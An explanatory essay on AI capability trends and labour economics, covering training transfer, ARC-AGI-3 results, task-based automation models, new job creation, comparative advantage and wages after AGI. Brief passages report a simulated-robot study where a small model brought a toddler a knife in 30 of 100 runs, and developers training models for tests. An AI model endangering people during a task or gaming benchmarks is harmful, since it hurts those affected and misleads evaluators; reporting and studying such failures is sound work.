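If a single ability determined all the scores, training a model on mathematics should improve it at nearly everything. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* by training two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training makes successful ones more likely. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming, but again did not help on every test.

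Cheng and colleagues think such training mainly changes how often a model uses the strategies it already has. They compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, and only about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the 16 attempts made before training.

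Their mathematical model explains how the same training can help with one task and hurt with another. Suppose that before mathematics training, an AI model would approach an unfamiliar problem with strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that the training favors A and B. In the limiting case they analyze, the trained model stops using C and keeps A and B in their old proportions. The chance of choosing a strategy that works then rises from 30% to 37.5% (30/80) if only B works on the new problem, but falls from 20% to zero if only C does.

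Transfer between mathematics and other kinds of reasoning also seems lopsided. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. All four kinds of training improved its mathematics, but its logic and puzzle-solving improved mainly with practice in those domains. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several proposed solutions. Practice on mathematics made them better at choosing between programs, but practice on programs did little for mathematics. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), mathematics training raised two small models' scores on general reasoning and programming only slightly or not at all.

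All these experiments used small models, and transfer may be stronger in the largest ones. But Epoch AI points out that the leading developers invest heavily in specialized training material for particular industries. They would have less reason to do so if training on mathematics and code were enough, although they might buy it even if transfer works well.

Robotics provides some evidence for strong transfer. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control systems, reports that language models took the top two places in its index in November, ahead of every system whose architecture was designed for robots. Its measure of the leading system's relative ability rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. But outsiders don't know what these models were trained on, so some of this progress may come from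 training on robot tasks.

Transfer can affect conduct as well as skill, since narrow training sometimes changes a model's behavior broadly.

### Quick learning

The best-known test of quick learning is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and a set of permitted actions. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number taken by people playing the game for the first time. To score 100%, the AI must finish every level of every game in no more actions than the human baseline.

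The best ARC-AGI-3 score that ARC Prize had verified for a leading model was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a more favorable one (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By December, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% in the more favorable setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

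The two setups differ in memory. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other preserves the model's reasoning between steps and compresses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two changes had helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With them, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official setup. The low scores of early 2026 were therefore partly due to forgetting, and they understated how well the models could learn.

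This kind of learning does not require changing the model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that ran an open model on limited hardware without internet access. Its agents tried short series of moves and wrote down the rules they had confirmed, the ideas they had ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. The system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard without training on the test games.

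The games make learning easy in one respect, because each move gets an immediate response and a mistake takes only a few more moves to fix. A new employee might wait months to find out whether a decision was good. High scores are therefore strong evidence that a system learns quickly when experiments are quick and mistakes are easy to fix, but weaker evidence that it would learn most jobs quickly.

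Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test that is closer to physical work. The firm, which benchmarks AI models, had language models write and run code to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten household and industrial tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, fitting a part onto a cart and loading a dishwasher.

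For each task, a model had five practice episodes, each in a new scene. It could keep only the files it wrote, such as notes and code. It then faced ten new scenes, starting each time from a copy of those files. The rooms, lighting and task details differed from those in practice, so memorizing the practice rooms would have helped little.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. It succeeded in all 30 episodes involving the piano, an abacus and the cart, but in only 31 of the other 70. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 combined attempts, the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack and no laundry in the washing machine.

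### Uneven ability

The robot test is an extreme case of a common pattern. The models could work out a sum and show it on an abacus, but could not pick up a shirt and put it in a machine. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found a related gap in judgment by testing five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. The smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the rate in ordinary use would be different.

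A model's accuracy also doesn't show whether, when it doesn't know an answer, it guesses or declines to give one. AA-Omniscience, one of the tests listed in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accounts for this by penalizing wrong answers but not declining to answer.

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, the first gives 18 wrong answers and declines 12 questions, while the second gives one wrong answer and declines 29. Somebody has to check all 88 of the first model's answers because the wrong ones are mixed in with the right ones. With the second model, a person can mostly just handle the 29 declined questions. The first model therefore leaves far more work for people, even though the two are equally accurate.

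Good test scores don't guarantee good work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the newer versions of these two. None met the standard for an employee, even though the newer versions were top of Epoch's general capability index. Hong, Burnham and Bye say tests can mislead because test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, and because developers sometimes train models for the test.

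Models differ more on longer assignments. In ORGWorld, a simulation of nine-hour workdays in which agents handle changing duties and follow an organization's rules, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models completed less than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). A model with a high average can also be weak in one subject. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 11 expert fields, from chip design to law, but found it bad at software engineering.

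Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, with gaps in some areas. He adds that the gaps are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe. That is a problem for employers, who need to know which parts of a job still require a person.

### Why one weak skill matters

Many jobs are chains of steps that all have to go right. Suppose an AI system succeeds 99% of the time on nine steps of a ten-step job and 60% of the time on the tenth. If the steps are independent, the success rate for the whole job is about 55%. Making the nine good steps perfect would raise that rate only to 60%, while giving the tenth step to a person who gets it right 99% of the time would raise it to about 90%. An employer would therefore keep the person, and further progress on the other nine steps would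 do little to change that.

Even if AI does one step of a job poorly, the employer may need fewer people. If that step takes a tenth of the working time, one person could handle it for ten times as much output, and employment would stay the same only if customers wanted that much more. Economists call such a step a bottleneck, and it affects wages as well as the number of jobs. Employers can also redesign work to avoid relying on a machine's weak skill, as factories do when they bring parts to a robot in a fixed position.

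It is hard to predict from a weak skill's recent history how long it will stay weak. The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months. In robotics, Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, and then the leading system's odds of success rose 21-fold in three months. Playground calculates that if the pace since September continues, within a year the top system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots. But Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that past forecasts about robots have often been too optimistic. In 2005, a South Korean minister predicted that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

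## New work for people after automation

People can keep a job for a while when machines do parts of it badly. Once the machines improve, those people have to find other work, and in the past most of them did. About 41% of American workers were in agriculture in 1900. By 2000 about 2% were, yet unemployment was 4%.

### The lump-of-labor fallacy

People who expect machines to cause permanent unemployment sometimes assume that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so each job a machine takes leaves one fewer for people. Economists call this the *lump-of-labor fallacy*. The British economist David Schloss named it in 1891, when some workers held back their output to avoid taking work from others.

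Suppose a town spends $100,000 a year on shirts and a new machine halves the price. Customers may buy more shirts. If they buy the same number, they have $50,000 left to spend on other things, such as restaurant meals, which someone has to cook and serve. If they put the money in a bank, the bank can lend it to someone building a house. The money saved by using less labor in one place pays for more work in another, so the total amount of work is not fixed.

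The example shows that there will be more work to do, but it assumes that people will do it. If machines could also cook and serve the meals, the $50,000 would go to the owners of those machines. Kohler, in *Will we ever run out of new jobs?*, accepts that the lump-of-labor argument is a fallacy but still thinks people could run out of jobs. In Kohler's view, the long-run outcome depends on whether people can keep moving into new tasks. A warning about AGI therefore need not commit the fallacy, though it may be wrong for other reasons.

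### A race between automation and new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the model that most of this debate now uses. *The race between machines and humans* (2016) explains it plainly, and *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) gives the full version.

In one economic model, all the tasks in the economy lie on a line, from the oldest and simplest on the left to the newest and most complex on the right. Machines can do every task up to a boundary, I, and people do the rest, up to the newest task, N. People have a comparative advantage in new tasks, meaning that their advantage over machines grows toward the right. I moves right when inventors automate another task, and N moves right when somebody creates a new one. Each new task replaces the oldest, so the total number of tasks stays the same.

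Suppose the economy has 100 tasks and buyers spend the same amount on each. Machines do tasks 1 to 40 and people do tasks 41 to 100, so workers get 60% of all income. This percentage is the *labor share*. In this simple version it always equals (N − I)/100, where N is the highest-numbered task and I is the highest-numbered task that machines do. If machines take over ten more tasks, I rises to 50. If ten new tasks also replace tasks 1 to 10, people do tasks 51 to 110. That is 60 tasks, as before, though not the same 60, and the labor share stays at 60%. If only four new tasks appear, replacing tasks 1 to 4, people do tasks 51 to 104, which is 54 tasks, and the labor share falls to 54%.

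| Each time machines take over ten tasks | Labor share at the start | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten new tasks appear | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Four new tasks appear | 60% | 54% | 30% |
| No new tasks appear | 60% | 50% | 10% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish three effects on the demand for labor. In the *displacement effect*, machines take over tasks that people did. In the *productivity effect*, machines make production cheaper, so the economy grows and employers want more labor for the tasks that people still do. In the *reinstatement effect*, new tasks that people do better than machines raise the demand for labor.

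Wages can fall even though automation makes the economy richer. If total income is 100, workers with a 60% share earn 60. If their share drops to 50%, total income has to grow to 120 for them to earn 60 again. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces might raise income to 103, leaving workers with 51.5. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a "so-so" technology, and in their model it is worse for workers than one that raises productivity much more.

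Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, used US industry data to estimate how much displacement by automation reduced the demand for labor and how much new tasks raised it. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced demand by about 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by about 0.47%, so the two almost canceled out. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to about 0.70% a year and the effect of new tasks fell to about 0.35%. They inferred both effects from changes in the labor share within industries, after allowing for changes in wages and the cost of machines, so other causes of a falling share could distort the result. If the estimates are roughly right, new tasks stopped keeping up with automation long before language models existed.

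An economic mechanism may explain why automation and the creation of new tasks stayed in balance in the earlier period. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation makes labor cheaper, which makes it more profitable to invent tasks for people than to automate further, so a burst of automation tends to correct itself. This depends on the methods for producing future inventions staying the same. If automating a task becomes permanently easier relative to creating one, labor's share of income settles permanently at a lower level. General-purpose AI could well be a change of this kind, since a company that has such a system no longer needs to invent a machine for each task.

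### Where new work came from

Economists long had little direct evidence about new tasks. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) drew such evidence from the US Census Bureau's files. Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and clerks look up each description in an index of about 35,000 job titles. When clerks repeatedly find a title that fits no entry, managers decide whether to add it. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "Mental-health counselor" in 1970, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010.

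The researchers compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 and removed entries that only reworded an old title. For example, they left out "Software applications developer" because the index already had "Software developer". They estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles added since 1940. The figure was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers.

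The 60% is approximate because the census doesn't count how many people hold each title. If 30% of the titles in an occupation were new, the researchers assumed that 30% of its workers held them. They could check this assumption against the complete records of the 1940 census, where occupations with more new titles did have more workers in those titles, but not proportionally more. A new title also doesn't always mean a new kind of work. For example, people painted fingernails long before "Technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000.

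The study's most important finding for AI concerns the inventions behind the new job titles. Autor and colleagues used software to compare the text of US patents since 1920 with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers did. A 1976 patent for automatic mail processing matched mail handlers. They counted a patent as augmentation, meaning that it improved an occupation's output or made it more varied, if it resembled what the occupation produced. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched nail technicians. Many patents counted as both.

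New job titles appeared in occupations with many augmentation patents, and employment there grew. Automation patents did not lead to new titles, and employment fell in the occupations they affected. To test whether the patents were the cause, the researchers looked at changes that stemmed from breakthrough inventions two decades earlier and found the same pattern.

So automation did not create new work in the occupations it affected. New work appeared because inventors were also producing a different kind of technology at the same time. But the study compares occupations with each other, so it would miss new work created when customers save money on an automated product and spend it elsewhere. That spending probably matters, because new job titles appeared faster in occupations where an aging or growing population raised demand, and more slowly in those facing competition from Chinese imports.

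Before 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, for people without a college education, in low-paid personal and health services. The researchers also found signs that automation has reduced employment more strongly since 1980, while augmentation has not increased it any more than before, though they warn that their measures are too rough to settle this.

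### Cases in which people or animals were left behind

Both sources of evidence suggest that people find new work after automation because they can learn new tasks sooner, or more cheaply, than anyone can build machines to do them. For a period after a new task appears, employers have to hire people to do it. For most of the industrial age this period lasted decades, because each task needed its own machine and many tasks were too rare to justify building one.

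Horses did not meet this condition. Steam engines replaced them at mines, and railways replaced long-distance coaches, yet the number of horses kept growing because a richer economy had more carts and carriages for them to pull. An observer in 1900 could have pointed out that new work for horses had kept appearing for a century. Then engines became cheap and small enough to do nearly all the pulling. The number of horses and similar animals in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, according to figures that Kohler quotes from the physicist Max Tegmark.

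In 1952, the economist Wassily Leontief used the example of horses to argue that labor would become less and less important. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and complex activities. A horse could pull new things but could not learn to repair an engine or keep accounts. This explains why demand for human labor did not collapse as demand for horses did after 1915. But the advantage is relative to the machine, so it may not hold for every future machine. People would lack it, as horses did, if a system could learn new tasks faster and more cheaply than they could.

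Owners stopped breeding horses once the animals cost more to feed than they earned, and slaughtered many of them. The analogy to workers is also weak because people can vote, own shares in companies and pass laws about who may do which work, so a fall in the value of their labor need not leave them as badly off.

The number of bank tellers in the United States rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, even though cash machines took over part of their job. Total employment grew much faster over the same period. According to the economist James Bessen, the average city branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks increased the number in cities by 43%. For every 20 tellers in city branches in 1988, there were therefore about 18.6 in 2004, which means the new branches replaced most of the lost jobs. Customers later began to bank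 on their phones and no longer needed the branch, and by 2023 the country had only about 350,000 tellers.

Toll collectors had no reprieve from automation like the one bank tellers had. Cameras and electronic tags can do nearly all of their work, and making toll collection cheaper does not create demand for more of it. The Pennsylvania Turnpike laid off about 500 people in 2020 when it switched to electronic tolls. Both occupations shrank without reducing total employment, because the people who left could do other jobs that machines could not. This pattern can continue even when an entire occupation disappears. General-purpose AI threatens it only if AI can also do the jobs that displaced workers would move to.

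New work also doesn't always pay better. The historian Robert Allen estimated that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in the 1840s. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by another 90% and real wages by 123%. Other historians have estimated faster wage growth in the early decades, so the length and depth of the pause are in dispute.

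Allen blamed a shortage of capital, not a lack of new jobs. The new technology raised the demand for capital, such as factories and machines, and profits grew faster than wages until owners had saved and invested enough. After that, the extra capital made workers more valuable. The pattern held for the country as a whole, but for many workers the recovery took longer than a working life. Britain had about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in the 1820s and about 43,000 in 1850.

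### Whether people could run out of new tasks

The task model shows how automation could outpace the creation of new tasks for people, but not whether machines could eventually do every task. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study what happens as machines approach that point. They rank tasks by complexity, measured by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that the maximum complexity machines can handle grows exponentially. If the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit, machines eventually reach it and no task is left that only people can do; otherwise, some such tasks always remain. The human brain's finite capacity is a reason to think there is a limit.

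Korinek and Suh do not treat new jobs as a way for workers to escape automation. They break work down into basic mental operations, much smaller than the tasks in a job description, and argue that inventions only combine these operations in new ways. For example, writing instructions for AI systems, which looked like a new job in 2023, consisted of things people had done before: deciding what one wants, putting it into words, reading the result and judging whether to try again. A machine that had mastered each operation and could also combine them could do a new job as soon as the job appeared.

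In their model, wages are high as long as the tasks that only people can do are enough to keep everyone busy. After that, some people have to compete with machines for tasks that either could do, and wages fall to what a machine earns. If K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labor, in units where one of each can do equal work, this happens when

share of tasks that machines can do = K / (K + L)

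With equal amounts of capital and labor, the point comes when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labor, it comes at 10/11, or about 91%. Wages can start falling before that point, and the fall can be steep. In one example with ten times as much capital, wages rise quickly until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and a fall of about 85% begins soon afterward.

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

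| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, with no end | They rise along with output, by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
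| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The fourth scenario resembles Allen's account of early industrial Britain. Wages recover because people keep investing until there is enough capital to make labor scarce again.

Even with an endless supply of hard tasks, wages can stop rising if automation moves too fast. With the numbers used in the simulations, wages keep rising only while machines take over less than about 18% of the remaining human tasks each year. Below about 9%, faster automation makes wages grow faster. Adding a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, makes the outcome worse for workers because it limits how much capital the economy can build up. In a simulation where such a resource earns 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years, even though the supply of human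 tasks never runs out.

The high value of labor is fairly recent. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, points out that land was the scarce resource before industrialization, and that labor replaced it only when machines and technology began to grow much faster than the population. Cheap machines that could do everything would end the scarcity of labor, as industry ended the scarcity of land.

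Kohler thinks new work for people depends on how quickly AI learns unfamiliar tasks, rather than on how complex those tasks are. Economic forecasting may be endlessly complex, but economists do it imperfectly with limited brains, and an employer only asks whether a machine would do it better for the money. So people could lose even tasks with no upper limit on their complexity. Kohler argues that once AI learns unfamiliar tasks at least as fast and as well as people, at the same cost or less, the time between a task's appearance and its automation falls to zero.

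The number of tasks left for people depends on this interval. If two new tasks out of 100 appear each year and machines take 30 years to catch up with each one, people have 2 × 30 = 60 tasks at any time, the same number as at the start of the earlier example. If machines catch up in five years, people have only ten. AI might also speed up the creation of new tasks, and 12 a year would bring the number back to 60. But machines would still be able to do each task after five years, so someone who needed two years of training would have three years to earn back the cost.

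When Kohler wrote, AI needed large amounts of data to learn anything, so people had time to move into new tasks before AI could do them. That time has since shortened, as the results on unfamiliar puzzle games show. But the same models still fall short of the standard for an employee, and many jobs give feedback too slowly for quick practice. The time has therefore shortened most for computer tasks where mistakes show up at once. It may stay long for other work, such as nursing or running a small firm.

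### Overseeing AI and serving people

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. Work has changed this much before. Most jobs before the Industrial Revolution involved manual labor, and much factory work now consists of monitoring and controlling machines. Describing exactly what one wants takes a surprising amount of effort, as people who have outsourced software projects know. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in these roles, because a poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable.

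The sociologist Karen Levy points out that truck drivers do much more than drive. They inspect the truck twice a day, keep refrigerated food at the right temperature, secure loads, make repairs and deal with customers and paperwork. Levy expects automation to reach these tasks much later than highway driving.

The prediction about oversight is convincing for AI systems that make frequent mistakes, but less so for reliable ones, because machines can also learn to check work. The essay lists AI judges and simple AI systems that supervise more capable ones among the promising methods of control. It also argues that requiring a person to approve every action wastes most of the benefit of automation, so companies that do this will lose to those that don't. One person would then have to oversee a lot of work, so these roles would employ as many people as before only if customers bought much more.

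Other jobs may survive because customers want a person to do them. Computers have played better chess than people since the 1990s, but audiences still follow human champions. Parents may want a human teacher for a young child even if a machine teaches equally well. The law could also reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh call jobs like these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, enough such jobs can keep wages growing even after machines can technically do everything.

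Demand for human service as such does not depend on people learning faster than machines, so quick learning by AI would not remove it, but how large this demand would be is uncertain. If customers spent 10% of their money on it and machines did everything else, workers would earn about 10% of income, compared with 60% in the earlier example. That could still be a good living in a very rich economy, and people might spend a larger share on human company once other things were cheap. But tastes can change, as with the many customers who once liked talking to a teller and now prefer the phone.

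### Employment since ChatGPT

The evidence of harm so far is mostly about young workers. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) lists five studies from 2024 to 2026 in which junior workers did worse in occupations more exposed to AI. In the best known of these, Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues at Stanford used records from ADP, a large US payroll company. They reported in August 2025 that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with their work. This is consistent with *New Frontiers*, which found that automation and augmentation patents had different effects.

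Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard compared US firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that had not. Junior employment fell at the adopters, mainly because they hired fewer people rather than laying more off. The timing makes these results hard to interpret. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just after technology companies had hired unusually many people. Both research teams try to separate the effect of AI from such causes, but young programmers were exposed to all of them at once.

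Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark, although workers had taken them up quickly and reported saving about 3% of their time. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and ruled out average effects larger than 1% on either measure. About 8% of workers said that chatbots had created new tasks for them. Some of these workers did not use chatbots themselves, such as teachers who now had to check whether students had used one for homework. These new tasks are reinstatement on a small scale, though extra tasks within an existing job do not necessarily lead to more hiring.

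Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, reviews a wider range of studies and finds similar disagreement. Before generative AI, employment in Europe grew in occupations exposed to AI, mostly among highly skilled workers. Another study found that AI adoption reduced employment across local labor markets in the United States. Ruan concludes that the effects depend on the task, the country's institutions and how long researchers wait before measuring.

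The Danish result is the strongest evidence against large early effects, because the records are precise and cover actual use of AI instead of estimated exposure. It contradicts the American findings less directly than it seems to, because an average over all workers can hide a fall among the youngest, and people who have not been hired have no earnings to compare. Both the Danish and the Stanford results also apply to the chatbots of 2025 and earlier, which were much less capable than the agents of late 2026.

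New job titles have started to appear, but few openings use them. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) counted about 1,500 US openings for an "AI Reviewer" and 1,460 for an "AI Workflow Designer" on the website Indeed in early 2026, or about one opening for every 54,000 employed Americans. The study assumes that new tasks will make up for 50–80% of the work lost to AI agents, a range it takes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's findings about earlier machines. Its forecast is therefore not evidence that AI will follow the earlier pattern.

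Counting new job titles may be the wrong way to look for new work at this stage. The Wright brothers gave their occupation as "Inventor, aeroplane" in the 1910 census, but "Airplane designer" entered the census index of occupations only in 1950. *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis* (2026) uses 8.2 million US résumés to test whether AI work is becoming an occupation of its own, and cites signs that it is spreading through existing occupations instead. By 2025, 51% of job postings that required AI skills were outside information technology. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) makes the related point that employers may change the tasks within a job instead of the number of jobs, a change that employment figures would miss.

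Fewer junior jobs could also leave people less prepared for new work, because they learn much of what they know from more experienced colleagues. In Ide's model, novices accept low wages in exchange for this training. When machines take over the routine work, top experts need fewer novices, and novices cannot keep their places by accepting less pay once wages reach zero. Some end up with less skilled mentors, learn less and later pass on less. Output rises when firms first adopt the machines, but growth can then slow, even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. Technology that creates new tasks for novices has the opposite effect, because the best experts then take on more novices.

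## Wages and growth when workers can be copied

New work helps people only if it pays enough, and over the long run it usually has. Workers in rich countries have kept earning more than half of national income, while output per person has grown at a fairly even pace. Both patterns depended partly on nobody being able to manufacture workers. That would change if companies could copy AI systems that do the same work as people.

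### Comparative advantage

Suppose an AI system and a person can each see patients or design electrical equipment. In an hour, the AI can see 5 patients or finish 20 designs, and the person can see 1 patient or finish 1 design. Each has ten hours, and ten patients are waiting.

| Who sees the ten patients | Designs by the AI | Designs by the person | Total designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI, in two hours | 160 | 10 | 170 |
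| The person, in ten hours | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but the total is higher if the person sees the patients. In the time each takes to see one patient, the AI could finish four designs and the person only one. Economists call what a producer gives up by doing one job instead of another the *opportunity cost*. The producer with the lower opportunity cost has the comparative advantage in that job.

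Opportunity cost also sets the limits of the person's pay. If a design sells for $100, the AI time spent on each patient could have produced $400 worth of designs. A clinic would therefore pay the person up to $400 an hour to see patients, and the person would accept anything above the $100 an hour that designing brings in.

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues from this principle that most people could have well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better than people at everything. He uses a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals. Compute, however abundant, is likewise finite, so its owners will use it where it earns most and leave other work to people. Smith adds that customers in a very rich society would pay generously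 for that work. For example, if the average income were $10 million a year, people would hardly notice a $2,000 doctor's bill.

The argument requires AI to be limited by something human brains don't use, such as compute. Energy doesn't qualify because people need it too. If companies could turn any amount of energy into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford fuel or food. In Noahpinion's 2026 repost of the essay, Smith stresses that he had said only that good jobs were possible, and he favors laws that stop data centers from taking too much energy and land.

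He was less worried about this danger in his original essay. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so he reasoned that something other than energy was making compute expensive. But Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) writes in *Financing the AI Buildout* that power, transmission lines and suitable sites now matter as much to the expansion of AI as better models and chips. This change weakens the essay's argument, because people also need power and land.

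### When another copy costs little

Jan Kulveit objected in 2026 that opportunity cost assumes a producer cannot be in two places at once. If the owner of an AI system can start another copy, the system can see patients without giving up design work, and the owner pays only to run the second copy.

Suppose that anyone can run a copy for $10 an hour. Competition then brings the price of seeing a patient down to $2 and the price of a design down to 50 cents. The person still has a comparative advantage in seeing patients, but now earns at most $2 an hour for it. Kulveit points out that the theory is compatible with wages at one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. When wages are this low, small costs can end employment altogether, because nobody hires a person whose work is worth $2 an hour if explaining the job and checking the results costs $3. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that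 no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

Readers had already told Smith that he underestimated how cheap compute would get. He replied that cheaper AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more AI, so the opportunity cost of using it keeps rising. This is true of the most valuable uses of AI, but wages depend on the least valuable use that is still worth the compute, because that is the work an extra copy would do. If companies add copies faster than anyone finds good uses for them, the value of that marginal use falls.

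How badly copying hurts workers depends on which other things stay scarce. In the example, the $2 earned for an hour with a patient buys four designs at the new prices, just as $400 did at the old ones. If AI made food and housing cheaper to the same degree, the person would be no worse off. But AI can't make more land in the middle of a city, and someone who pays $1,000 a month in rent can't live on $2 an hour.

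### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, who also helped build the task model of automation, works out where wages and growth would settle once AGI exists. He assumes that developers find a way to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Compute here includes the energy machines need for physical work. If patients prefer a human therapist, the model treats therapy as work that takes a lot of compute, on the assumption that a good enough machine would change their minds.

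For each kind of work,

amount done = labor + compute / α

where α is the compute needed to replace one worker. If α is 10, then 50 units of compute do as much as five people.

Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing unless the amount of *bottleneck work* grows too or its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. *Supplementary work* can stay at a fixed level while everything else grows, without becoming extremely expensive. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality, judicial work and perhaps academic economics as examples.

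Compute eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, even though comparative advantage might seem to suggest that people and machines would each keep their own specialties. Suppose that only people did one essential job, such as repairing the power grid. Compute would keep growing but the number of people would not, so everything else would expand while the amount of repair work stayed the same. The value of a repair would rise until it was worth using compute for repairs too. People could still do repairs, but alongside machines.

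A small example shows what this does to wages. An economy has 100 workers and needs two kinds of work, and its output is the square root of the first amount times the second. One unit of compute can replace one worker. Before AGI, machines can do only the first kind of work, so people do the second, and

output = √(compute × workers)

After AGI, machines can do both. The best plan is to divide the combined supply of compute and workers equally between the two kinds of work, which gives

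output = (compute + workers) / 2

The wage in the table is what one more worker would add to output.

| Compute | Output before AGI | Wage | Labor share | Output after AGI | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 50% | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 1.00 | 50% | 250 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5.00 | 50% | 5,050 | 0.50 | 1% |

Before AGI, compute and labor are complements, so each new data center makes workers more valuable. After AGI, compute can substitute for workers, so adding more raises output without raising wages, and labor's share of income tends to zero.

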